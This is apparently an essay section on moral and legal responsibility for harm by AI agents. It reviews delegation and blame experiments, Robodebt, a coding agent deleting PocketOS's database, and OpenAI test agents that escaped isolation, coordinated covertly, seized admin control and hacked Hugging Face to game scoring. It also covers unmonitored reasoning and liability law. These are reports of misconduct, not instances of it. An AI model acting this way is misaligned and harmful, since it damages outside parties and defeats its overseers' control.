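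Köbis and colleagues also tested one of those four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It almost always lied about dice rolls when a user asked it to, but it would not help hide a violent crime. A developer can therefore truthfully advertise that its model refuses to help with serious crimes, even if the model still helps with small dishonest acts. Paying a family firm 60 days late is much closer to those small acts, which an ordinary office is more likely to ask for.

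### Do people feel less guilty?

There is little evidence that people who cheat through a machine expect to feel less guilty about it, although Bandura's theory implies that they should. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) tested the idea with a version of the dictator game in which either two humans or a human and a machine jointly decided how to divide the money. The type of partner had no effect on how responsible or guilty people felt, and only a small and insignificant effect on what they chose.

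This test measures feelings fairly directly, but it concerns sharing a decision rather than handing it over. Köbis and colleagues studied handing it over, and asked participants at the end how guilty and responsible they felt. The answers showed no clear pattern. People who set the dial to profit behaved much worse than those who reported in person, but the study did not show that they felt less guilty or responsible.

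That is some evidence against the theory, though it doesn't refute it. Bandura's claim is mainly about the guilt people expect before they act. These questions came afterwards, when people who disengage may feel more guilt, as Ogunfowora and colleagues found. Remorse over 25 cents is also hard to measure. A more useful experiment would ask people, just before they set the dial, how guilty they expected to feel.

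After trying all three ways of doing the task, 74% of participants in both the dice and the tax study said they would rather do it themselves in future. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who cheated shared it. These results fit badly with the idea that people are comfortable hiding behind machines.

### Who gets the blame?

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) brought 149 people into a laboratory, where some could either do a task themselves or delegate it. Those who suffered from a bad outcome could then reward or punish the person who had made that choice. The experiment therefore measured reward and punishment, not guilt. An earlier version of the paper (2021) described people as ridding themselves of guilt by delegating to machines, but the published abstract says that they avoid punishment more easily, which is a better description.

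After a bad outcome, people who had delegated to a machine received 12.96 units of the experimental currency on average, while people who had failed at the task themselves received 8.53. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). When the delegate was human, the averages were 8.26 and 7.29, and the difference was not significant. These results don't establish that machines shield people better than human delegates do, because the researchers did not test whether the first gap was larger than the second. Two gaps don't necessarily differ just because one is significant and the other is not. People also did not delegate significantly more often to machines than to humans.

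Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, report what looks like the opposite. In four online studies, a total of 1,801 people read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and had done something wrong. The first member was human, and the second was randomly assigned to be either a human or an AI system. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the first member. In some versions participants imagined being that person, and in others they judged someone else.

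| Study and participants | What the team had done | Who was the human? | Human's share with an AI teammate | Human's share with a human teammate | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302) | Discriminated against applicants | The participant | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602) | Falsified clients' finances | Someone else | About 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2 (602) | Put wrong numbers on files | Someone else | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
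| 3 (296) | Lent clients more than they could repay | The participant | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| 4 (601) | Discriminated against applicants | Someone else | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| 4 (601) | Discriminated against applicants | The participant | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

In every comparison, participants assigned the human more of the responsibility when the teammate was an AI, even when they were that human themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less free to act than a human colleague, since it works within limits that people set. In the second study, perceived freedom accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which having an AI teammate raised the human's share. They also tested whether the AI threatened people's sense of their own worth and whether people saw it as having less of a mind, and found support for neither explanation.

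The effects are moderate and consistent, but they come from one paper on one line of business, and the researchers did not register their predictions in advance. Participants imagined the scenario and had nothing to lose by accepting responsibility, whereas a real loan officer could lose her job. The scale also made them divide responsibility between the human and the software, with no option to blame the bank, the developer or nobody. Anyone who thought it silly to blame software therefore had to move the slider towards the human.

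Most importantly for agents, the AI in these stories worked alongside a person as a teammate, rather than being given a goal and left to pursue it. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect may reverse when people see the AI as having broad authority of its own, which is how many companies describe the agents they sell.

### A larger share of less blame

The two sets of results can both be right. Feier and colleagues let people withhold punishment altogether, while Nyilasy and colleagues asked only how to divide responsibility. If people assign less blame in total when a machine is involved, but put most of it on the human, then someone who delegated to a machine could be punished less than someone who did the harm in person and still be held more responsible than the machine.

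Bartling and Fischbacher's results with a die partly support this. When the second player made the unfair choice, receivers took an average of 5.27 points from the dictator and the second player together, a quarter of it from the dictator. When the die produced the unfair split, they took only 3.66 points, but over 80% from the dictator. Receivers had less to punish because nobody had directly chosen the unfair split, and they mostly punished the one person who had made a decision.

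People don't always treat an AI agent like a die. Kneer and Christen's participants assigned about as much responsibility in total when the pilot was a robot that made its own decisions as when the pilot was human. The more a machine seems to choose, the more blame people may shift to it, as they did to the second player in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment. If so, a company that wants to escape blame has a good reason to describe its agent as independent.

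Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a rule for predicting who gets the blame, in which each person's responsibility is their share of the total increase in the probability of the bad outcome. Receivers who correctly anticipated the players' behaviour would have expected an unfair split about 39% of the time. A dictator who delegated raised that probability only to 40%, and a second player who then chose the unfair split raised it to 100%, so the rule assigns nearly all the responsibility to the second player. Receivers punished the dictator more than the rule predicts, but across the versions of the experiment it still predicted punishment better than rules based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions.

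Under this rule, a payments manager who gives a reliable agent sensible instructions should get little blame for any harm, because the instructions barely raise the chance of it. A manager who tells an obedient agent to save cash by any means, knowing that it will pay small firms late, raises the chance of harm to nearly 100% and should get nearly all the blame. People can apply the rule only if they know what instructions the manager gave, so in practice managers may avoid blame because nobody checks.

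### From 25 cents to a payments office

Participants in these studies could gain at most 25 cents by cheating at dice, and the money came from a research budget. Lying in the die-roll test predicts some behaviour outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. People who lie about dice therefore also tend to cheat elsewhere, but this does not show that the effect of the dial carries over to decisions about real suppliers.

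Some features of an organisation would probably make cheating worse. The finance director's bonus is worth far more than 25 cents, and she can tell herself that holding on to cash protects jobs. One instruction to a payments agent covers thousands of payments, compared with ten die rolls in the experiment. Köbis and colleagues add that people delegate more when delegating is easier, so cheating could grow even if each request is as honest as before.

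Other features would improve behaviour. The box maker has a name and can telephone, and staff, unlike the anonymous participants, may worry about auditors. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may also leave more evidence than delegating to people. The experiments do not show which set of influences is stronger. The experiments also gave one person the whole decision, whereas at the wholesaler the director sets the target, the manager writes the instructions and a clerk approves the result. The researchers say their tasks had no social side, such as the chance to collude.

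I think the difference between interfaces is the finding most likely to carry over to organisations, because participants in the first study were assigned to interfaces at random. Faced with the same temptation, they were honest about 75% of the time when they had to spell out what the machine should do, and about 15% of the time when they only had to choose a goal. The baseline level of honesty and the size of the gap will be different in an office, but it would be surprising if the way people instruct a machine affected their honesty over a few cents but not over a bonus.

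Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret an instruction, and always letting people do the task themselves. The first recommendation is difficult to follow for every decision, since organisations buy agents to avoid writing out every rule, but it is manageable for the few decisions that can hurt someone. The wholesaler can let its agent work out how to match invoices to orders, and still require a person to write down, in plain words, which suppliers it may pay late.

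## How have organisations behaved when their automated systems caused harm?

Writing an instruction in plain words helps only if someone who can change it also knows what is wrong with it. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. Officials had written down the rule behind these demands, and one department had legal advice against it. Robodebt used simple arithmetic and no AI, but it is a good case to start with because a public inquiry questioned 115 witnesses about who had known what.

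In 2026, an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small software company. In another case that year, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### Robodebt

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, designed the scheme to recover overpayments going back to 2010. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but tax records gave only a total for the year. The system divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight, a method officials called income averaging.

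Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July, when the Australian tax year starts, and December, then lost her job and claimed unemployment benefit from January to June. While on benefit she truthfully reported no income. Averaging her income over the tax year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she appears to owe money she was entitled to keep. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law.

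According to The New Daily (2023), the Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims above 500,000, presumably because it includes people who received a demand but never paid. Some of the commission's witnesses were mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

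Human Services set out the idea in a June 2014 memo that did not identify the law as an obstacle. In October it told the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of welfare policy, but Human Services managers made clear that they would develop the proposal alone. Social Services asked for legal advice anyway, and in November it learned that the planned averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to the Law Society Journal, the Commissioner found no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time. In 2015 the Minister for Social Services put the scheme forward as a budget measure, while the minister's department held legal advice against it.

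Officials at Human Services, which ran the Robodebt scheme, could assume that Social Services, which was in charge of welfare policy, had no legal objection, while officials at Social Services could assume that the legal problem belonged to Human Services. Robodebt might look like bad communication between the two departments if nothing else had happened.

But the Robodebt scheme ran for years after the objections became public. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but that the government persisted until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous decisions. Each decision settled one person's debt and did not stop the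 scheme.

*'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes how lawyers at Social Services sought new advice to justify averaging in September 2017, almost three years after the advice against it. They asked for a justification when their department already had an opinion on file, so they do not seem to have been trying to find out whether the practice was lawful.

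Holmes's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), suggests moral disengagement as well as poor organisation. She was struck by how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was legal, how little anyone had thought about welfare recipients, and how far public servants would go to oblige ministers who wanted savings. Officials seem to have shown plenty of duty to their superiors but little accountability for the effects of their actions, which closely matches Bandura's distinction between the two.

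Holmes also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. This is harder to interpret, because people who hide something know that others would condemn it but may not condemn themselves. Officials also did not need the computer as an excuse, since they could defer to ministers.

The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and in 2020 the government agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. Nobody held a full inquiry into who had done what until 2022, after a party that had promised one won an election. The settlement could easily have ended the matter, as a payment might have at the wholesaler if nobody had opened the log.

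The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later investigated six people the inquiry had referred to it. It held no public hearings and reported in March 2026, almost 12 years after the first minute.

### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. On 24 April 2026, one of its coding agents deleted the company's live database and the backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted about 30 hours. Four organisations had a part in it:

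- PocketOS chose to use the agent. The agent found a token, a kind of password for software, and the company had not realised how much access it gave.
- Cursor made the coding tool, and so could decide which actions the agent must ask about before carrying them out.
- Anthropic developed Claude Opus 4.6, the model that ran inside Cursor.
- Railway, the cloud provider, stored the backups on the same volume as the live data, and let a single command delete both without asking for confirmation.

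The agent was working on a test copy of the system when it hit a password problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. None of the four had chosen that step. If Railway had asked for confirmation, or PocketOS had kept the token away from the agent, the mistake would probably have done little damage.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the founder, Jer Crane, put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's "deranged" decision. He pointed out that Railway had itself been promoting coding agents to its customers. Yet the headline of his own account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, blamed the AI, and he announced that the agent had "confessed in writing". Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied in public and helped restore the data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire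 Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).

The agent's confession deserves little weight. *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* in The Verge advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot. A language model asked why it did something will usually produce a fluent explanation, which may not describe what caused the action. The agent also cannot compensate anyone or redesign itself. Cursor and Anthropic can change how it behaves, so a useful answer has to come from them.

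Crane's criticism of Railway seems fair, but it covers only part of the chain. His customers had no contract with Railway. By his account, some of them cannot operate without PocketOS, which chose the agent and had no easy way to recover when the backups disappeared. PocketOS is in the same position towards a car rental company with no bookings as the wholesaler is towards its unpaid supplier.

There is little sign of moral disengagement here, since nobody gained from the deletion or seems to have expected it. Several organisations had each left a weakness that mattered only in combination with the others. This is an example of the problem of many hands, with the people spread across four companies.

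### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's case is simpler in one respect, because the same company developed the models, deployed them and was supposed to monitor them. In July 2026 it was testing how well they could hack by giving agents the 898 tasks of ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, inside an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. It left out safeguards that its public products have, to see what the models could do without them. The tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, some of which may be impossible.

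The agents were supposed to work separately, but many found a way to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring system. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task.

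OpenAI already had software that reads its agents' written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters report that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default.

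OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate may overstate what they would have caught in early July.

Even without these monitors, staff had several warnings. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
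|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the tests, and on-call staff advised that the tests did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. They took it offline and replaced it |
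| 7 July | The tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| 17 July | A day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | A tool raised an alert about agents inside OpenAI's network, and staff began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face, and announced its involvement |

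The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know what the message board meant, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were, and staff at a large laboratory deal with many alerts. But by 5 July OpenAI knew that agents in these tests had taken over part of its infrastructure, which makes it difficult to defend restarting the tests two days later without the monitors that read the agents' reasoning.

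The monitors would have found plenty of evidence in what the agents wrote. One agent that found the message board wrote that the activity there was "clearly unethical" and that it would not join in. Another stopped because its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Köbis and colleagues found that human agents often refuse dishonest requests that a model would carry out. Here some models did refuse, but this did not protect Hugging Face, because no monitor was reading the refusals and the other agents carried on.

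### Who decided, and what OpenAI said about it

OpenAI's account explains in detail how the agents behaved but names nobody who decided to leave the monitors off or restart the tests. In September, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* reported that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Employees also said that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

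If that report is right, the executives cannot claim that nobody had told them about the weakness, though they may not have foreseen an attack on another company. Their reply is also the most likely example of moral disengagement in this case, because a release date can make people stop asking what might go wrong. But they may have cited the deadline while sincerely believing that the risk was small, and brief emails are not enough to tell. The confusion over alerts looks more like poor organisation. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were unclear on these points.

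The outside investigation does not settle the question either. OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July, excluded its own response and its plans for improvement, and could remove non-public information from the text. Wijk and colleagues disclosed these terms and say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so. Critics in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argue that a company with so much control should not get credit for an independent investigation. The findings about the agents still rest on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, but this was so much material that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI's restrictions matter most for the question of responsibility, because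 the report shows what some agents wrote as they joined the attack but not what any manager was thinking when the tests restarted.

Over five weeks, OpenAI became more candid about its part in a security incident. On 21 July, it announced that it and Hugging Face would "partner to address" the incident (OpenAI, 2026). It wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test and that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover activity on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had detected, stopped and announced the intrusion. OpenAI's statement did not mention the warnings of May and June.

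By 26 August, OpenAI had published those warnings and written that the incident "should never have occurred". It wrote in the blog post that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report that they "could have". The technical report also calls the incident an outlier with a "rare and unexpected" combination of causes. That is hard to reconcile with an anonymous employee's remark to TIME, quoted by The Decoder, that models had broken out of their test environments before.

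### Comparing the cases

| | Robodebt | PocketOS | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Human Services designed the scheme, and a minister proposed it | PocketOS adopted the agent, and Railway allowed deletion without confirmation | OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards |
| Who knew of the weakness | Social Services, from November 2014 | Railway knew how its deletion command worked | A team at OpenAI, from late May |
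| Who could have stopped it | Ministers and both departments | PocketOS, Cursor or Railway, by limiting the agent beforehand | On-call staff on 27 June, or whoever approved the restart |
| Who answered | The government, after a court ruling and a change of government | Crane in public, and Railway by helping to restore the data | OpenAI, with a full report within six weeks |

None of these harms seems to be a responsibility gap in the narrow sense, although PocketOS comes closest. In the Robodebt and OpenAI cases, the problem was that some people had the warning and others had the power to act. Robodebt's averaging was simple enough to check by hand, so Matthias's worry about unpredictable machines does not explain why it lasted. OpenAI could not predict exactly what its agents would do, but it had already caught them escaping its controls.

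How people respond to a warning is better evidence of moral disengagement than the absence of a warning. At PocketOS, as far as the published accounts show, nobody received a warning. OpenAI carried on for about seven weeks after the problem was first seen, much of that time because people did not understand what they had seen. Robodebt, the simplest of the three systems, continued for about three years after critics made their objections public, and some officials worked to hide the legal problem. The case for moral disengagement is therefore strongest at Robodebt.

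### Is "the AI did it" a common defence?

In the cases above, the people in charge mostly blamed something other than the software. Robodebt officials deferred to ministers and withheld legal advice, and Crane blamed his cloud provider more than the agent. Organisations do sometimes blame the software, as when Air Canada in effect argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

AI Digests (2026) describes a dispute over an outage involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon said the cause was an engineer's overly broad access, while employees said Kiro had chosen on its own to destroy a live system. Both statements could be true, but neither fully explains who was responsible, because Amazon had let engineers work with such access and had been directing staff to use Kiro. After the outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

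Amazon sells Kiro, so saying "our agent decided to destroy a live system" would hurt its sales. A company that has only bought an agent has less to lose by blaming it. This suggests that deployers use this excuse more often than developers, but a handful of well-known cases cannot confirm it, partly because organisations that fix a problem quietly rarely make the news.

Some of the language of rogue machines comes from journalists. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes Altman as saying, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models." He does not use the word "rogue" in that statement, and he accepts that the incident was OpenAI's, though he is vague about what the company did wrong. *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) also describes the agent as going rogue,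 but reports that Crane warned of "systemic failures".

OpenAI had accepted responsibility more precisely a year earlier. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and withdrew it three days later. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) reports that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users who tried it liked it. OpenAI wrote, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call". This account identifies the decision, the evidence against it and the company's reason for going ahead, which critics can check.

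The same company then reportedly dismissed two employees' warnings about testing because it had a release date to meet. The two episodes involved different risks and perhaps different people, so they do not prove a habit, but they do show that a frank admission about one decision need not change how a company makes the next one. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI made a more specific commitment that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the on-call staff had to decide whether there was enough reason to stop the tests, whereas the new rule would require a reason to let them continue.

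## Who is liable in law when an AI agent causes harm?

OpenAI's promise about pausing tests was voluntary, and the company could drop it. But a court can order a company to pay or to change its conduct even if the company thinks it did nothing wrong. However, some of the parties behind an agent are much easier to sue than others.

Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, describe three grounds for holding someone liable. The most common is fault, where a person intended the harm or breached a duty of care. The second is strict liability, where a person is liable without being at fault, usually because they were well placed to prevent the harm, like the manufacturer of a dangerous product. Some writers also think that whoever profits from a risky activity should bear part of its cost, but few laws rest on that ground alone.

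Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an overview by an American law firm, lists four parties involved with an agent: the developer of the model, the vendor that turns the model into a product, the deployer, and the employee who sets the agent to work. A claimant has to find a legal rule that applies to one of them.

| Rule | What the claimant usually has to show | Whom it mostly reaches |
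|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for tools and staff | The company made a commitment through its software, or its employee did wrong at work | Deployer |
| Negligence | Someone breached a duty of care and so caused the loss | Any of the four |
| Product liability | The product had a defect that caused the harm | Developer and vendor |
| Consumer protection | A company behaved unfairly or misled people | Any company that deals with the public |
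| Computer crime | Someone entered a computer system without permission, and meant to or knew it | Whoever had that intention or knowledge |

### Responsibility for tools and staff

In law, an "agent" is a person who acts on someone else's behalf, such as an employee who signs contracts for a company. Software is not an agent in this sense. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

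Dickinson Wright points out that a company is worse off when the law treats its AI agent as an instrument. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for harm caused by an employee who was on a "frolic", meaning that he was acting purely for his own purposes, but a company cannot use that defence for an instrument. A wholesaler that replaces its bookkeeper with an agent therefore loses the defence. It also loses the bookkeeper's reluctance to do something that might cost her the job.

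Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a contract made by software can bind a company even if no person reviewed it. A wholesaler whose AI agent spent too much on stock overnight would therefore probably have to pay for the stock.

The best-known ruling about a company's chatbot is Moffatt v. Air Canada, from February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly answered that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected the argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including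 interest and fees.

Air Canada said it would comply with the decision. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, though Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result. The tribunal relied on a finding of carelessness and did not hold that a company must pay for every mistake its software makes.

Employers are also liable for wrongs their staff commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Custers and colleagues explain that the victim can claim from the company without working out which employee made the mistake, and the company then decides whether to take action against anyone. The problem of many hands is therefore much less serious for a victim than for someone who wants to know whom to blame.

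The law firm Dickinson Wright sums up the courts' attitude as "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does". This describes liability for a company's promises to its customers better than liability for accidents, because someone who has no contract with the deployer will usually have to prove that somebody was careless or that the product was defective.

### Carelessness and defective products

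A deployer is negligent if it used an agent without reasonable safeguards when it knew, or should have known, that this was risky. This test closely resembles the knowledge condition for blame. Showing that the agent misread one email proves little, so the victim needs records of the trials, permissions and warnings, all of which the defendant holds.

Product liability avoids part of this difficulty because the claimant can focus on the product instead of its makers' conduct. Dickinson Wright reports that American courts have started to treat AI systems as products. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed in 2025, without deciding whether the claims were true.

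Courts can also split a loss. In 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot driving system switched on hit a parked vehicle in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for his phone. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

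A jury's division of fault decides only the case before it. But this verdict is a useful example for anyone who sells or uses agents, because the jury found that the manufacturer shared fault with the driver even though the driver was obviously careless.

The vendor that supplies the software can be liable too. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination after companies using its screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024, a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025, the court also let other applicants over 40 join an age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. If the theory succeeds, a vendor could not avoid discrimination law by arguing that it only sold a tool.

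The European Union has rewritten its product liability rules, partly to address software. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must put it into national law. Software counts as a product, and the developer of a defective AI system is liable without proof of fault. Victims still have to prove the defect and that it caused the damage, but a court can presume either if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. It can also presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

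Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for things they use for work. A supplier whose £48,000 went to a fraudster has no claim, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have allowed courts to presume that a company's proven breach of duty led to what its AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses that lose money because of somebody else's agent therefore still depend on each country's ordinary law.

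### The defence that the AI acted alone

California has barred Air Canada's argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. It prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports.

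A company can still present evidence that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else shared the fault. Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines therefore still applies in California, but in a weaker form. A developer cannot excuse itself by arguing that its agent acted alone, but it can try to show that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what the agent did.

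Andrew Ferguson chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents* reports that in September 2026 he said he would "resist this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and rejected the idea that agents "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own". He argued that if "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

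Ferguson's conclusion is easier to accept than his account of the facts. He said that after companies claimed their agents had escaped control, audit trails showed the agents had done what people instructed them to do. But nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and unlike a hammer, the agents chose their own target. OpenAI may well be liable, but the better reason for holding it liable is that its staff had seen the agents escape and continued the tests.

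Ferguson's view also has no support in any rule, statute or court decision, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*. Brinsa recalls two cases from September 2024, when Ferguson was an ordinary commissioner. Ferguson opposed action against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake customer reviews, because he thought a provider was liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would use the product to break the law. On the same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay, which had misled customers about what its AI could do.

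Ferguson therefore seems most willing to act when a company gave the harmful instruction, knew of the danger or made false promises. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the research group that evaluated OpenAI's agents. An American company would also risk FTC action if it advertised careful human checks on its payments but gave its clerks 14 seconds for each one.

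### Harm that nobody intended

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, prohibits intentionally entering a computer without authorisation and allows victims who lose at least $5,000 to sue. Alston & Bird (2026) has no doubt that a person who knowingly did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a crime. An AI agent, however, has no intention in the sense the statute requires, and the company running it may not know what it is doing. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission during security tests.

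Prosecuting the company instead may not work, even if, as List argues, a company can bear responsibility its members do not share. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a company's criminal liability in the United States "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". One of its examples is a small trading firm whose AI agent trades when the human traders are unavailable. If the agent breaks the law overnight and no employee meant it to, prosecutors have no employee's intent to rely on.

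Suppose the wholesaler's agent cannot find an invoice, so it enters a supplier's system with a password from an old email, and nobody at the wholesaler finds out for a month. The supplier could still sue for negligence, but a hacking law that requires intention would not apply. This case fits Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap, because a clerk who did the same thing would have known she had no permission and would have been responsible.

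At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm asked Congress to make developers strictly liable and said that existing consumer protection and negligence law could reach companies in the meantime, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Another approach is to ask whether a human who did what the agent did would have broken the law. Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* objects that agents can do things a person would find very hard, which leaves judges and jurors without a clear comparison. For example, it is hard to imagine one person doing what 700 agents did together at Hugging Face.

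Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a more direct solution, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk describes separate tests for the two ends of the chain:

- **Operators**, meaning deployers, would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking.
- **Developers** would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards.

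Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either kind of company. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies could face prison.

The legal test for developers is the stronger one. Large developers test their models' hacking ability before release, so few could deny knowing about it, and the dispute in court would be over whether their safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI, for example, would have to explain why its monitors did not cover the tests.

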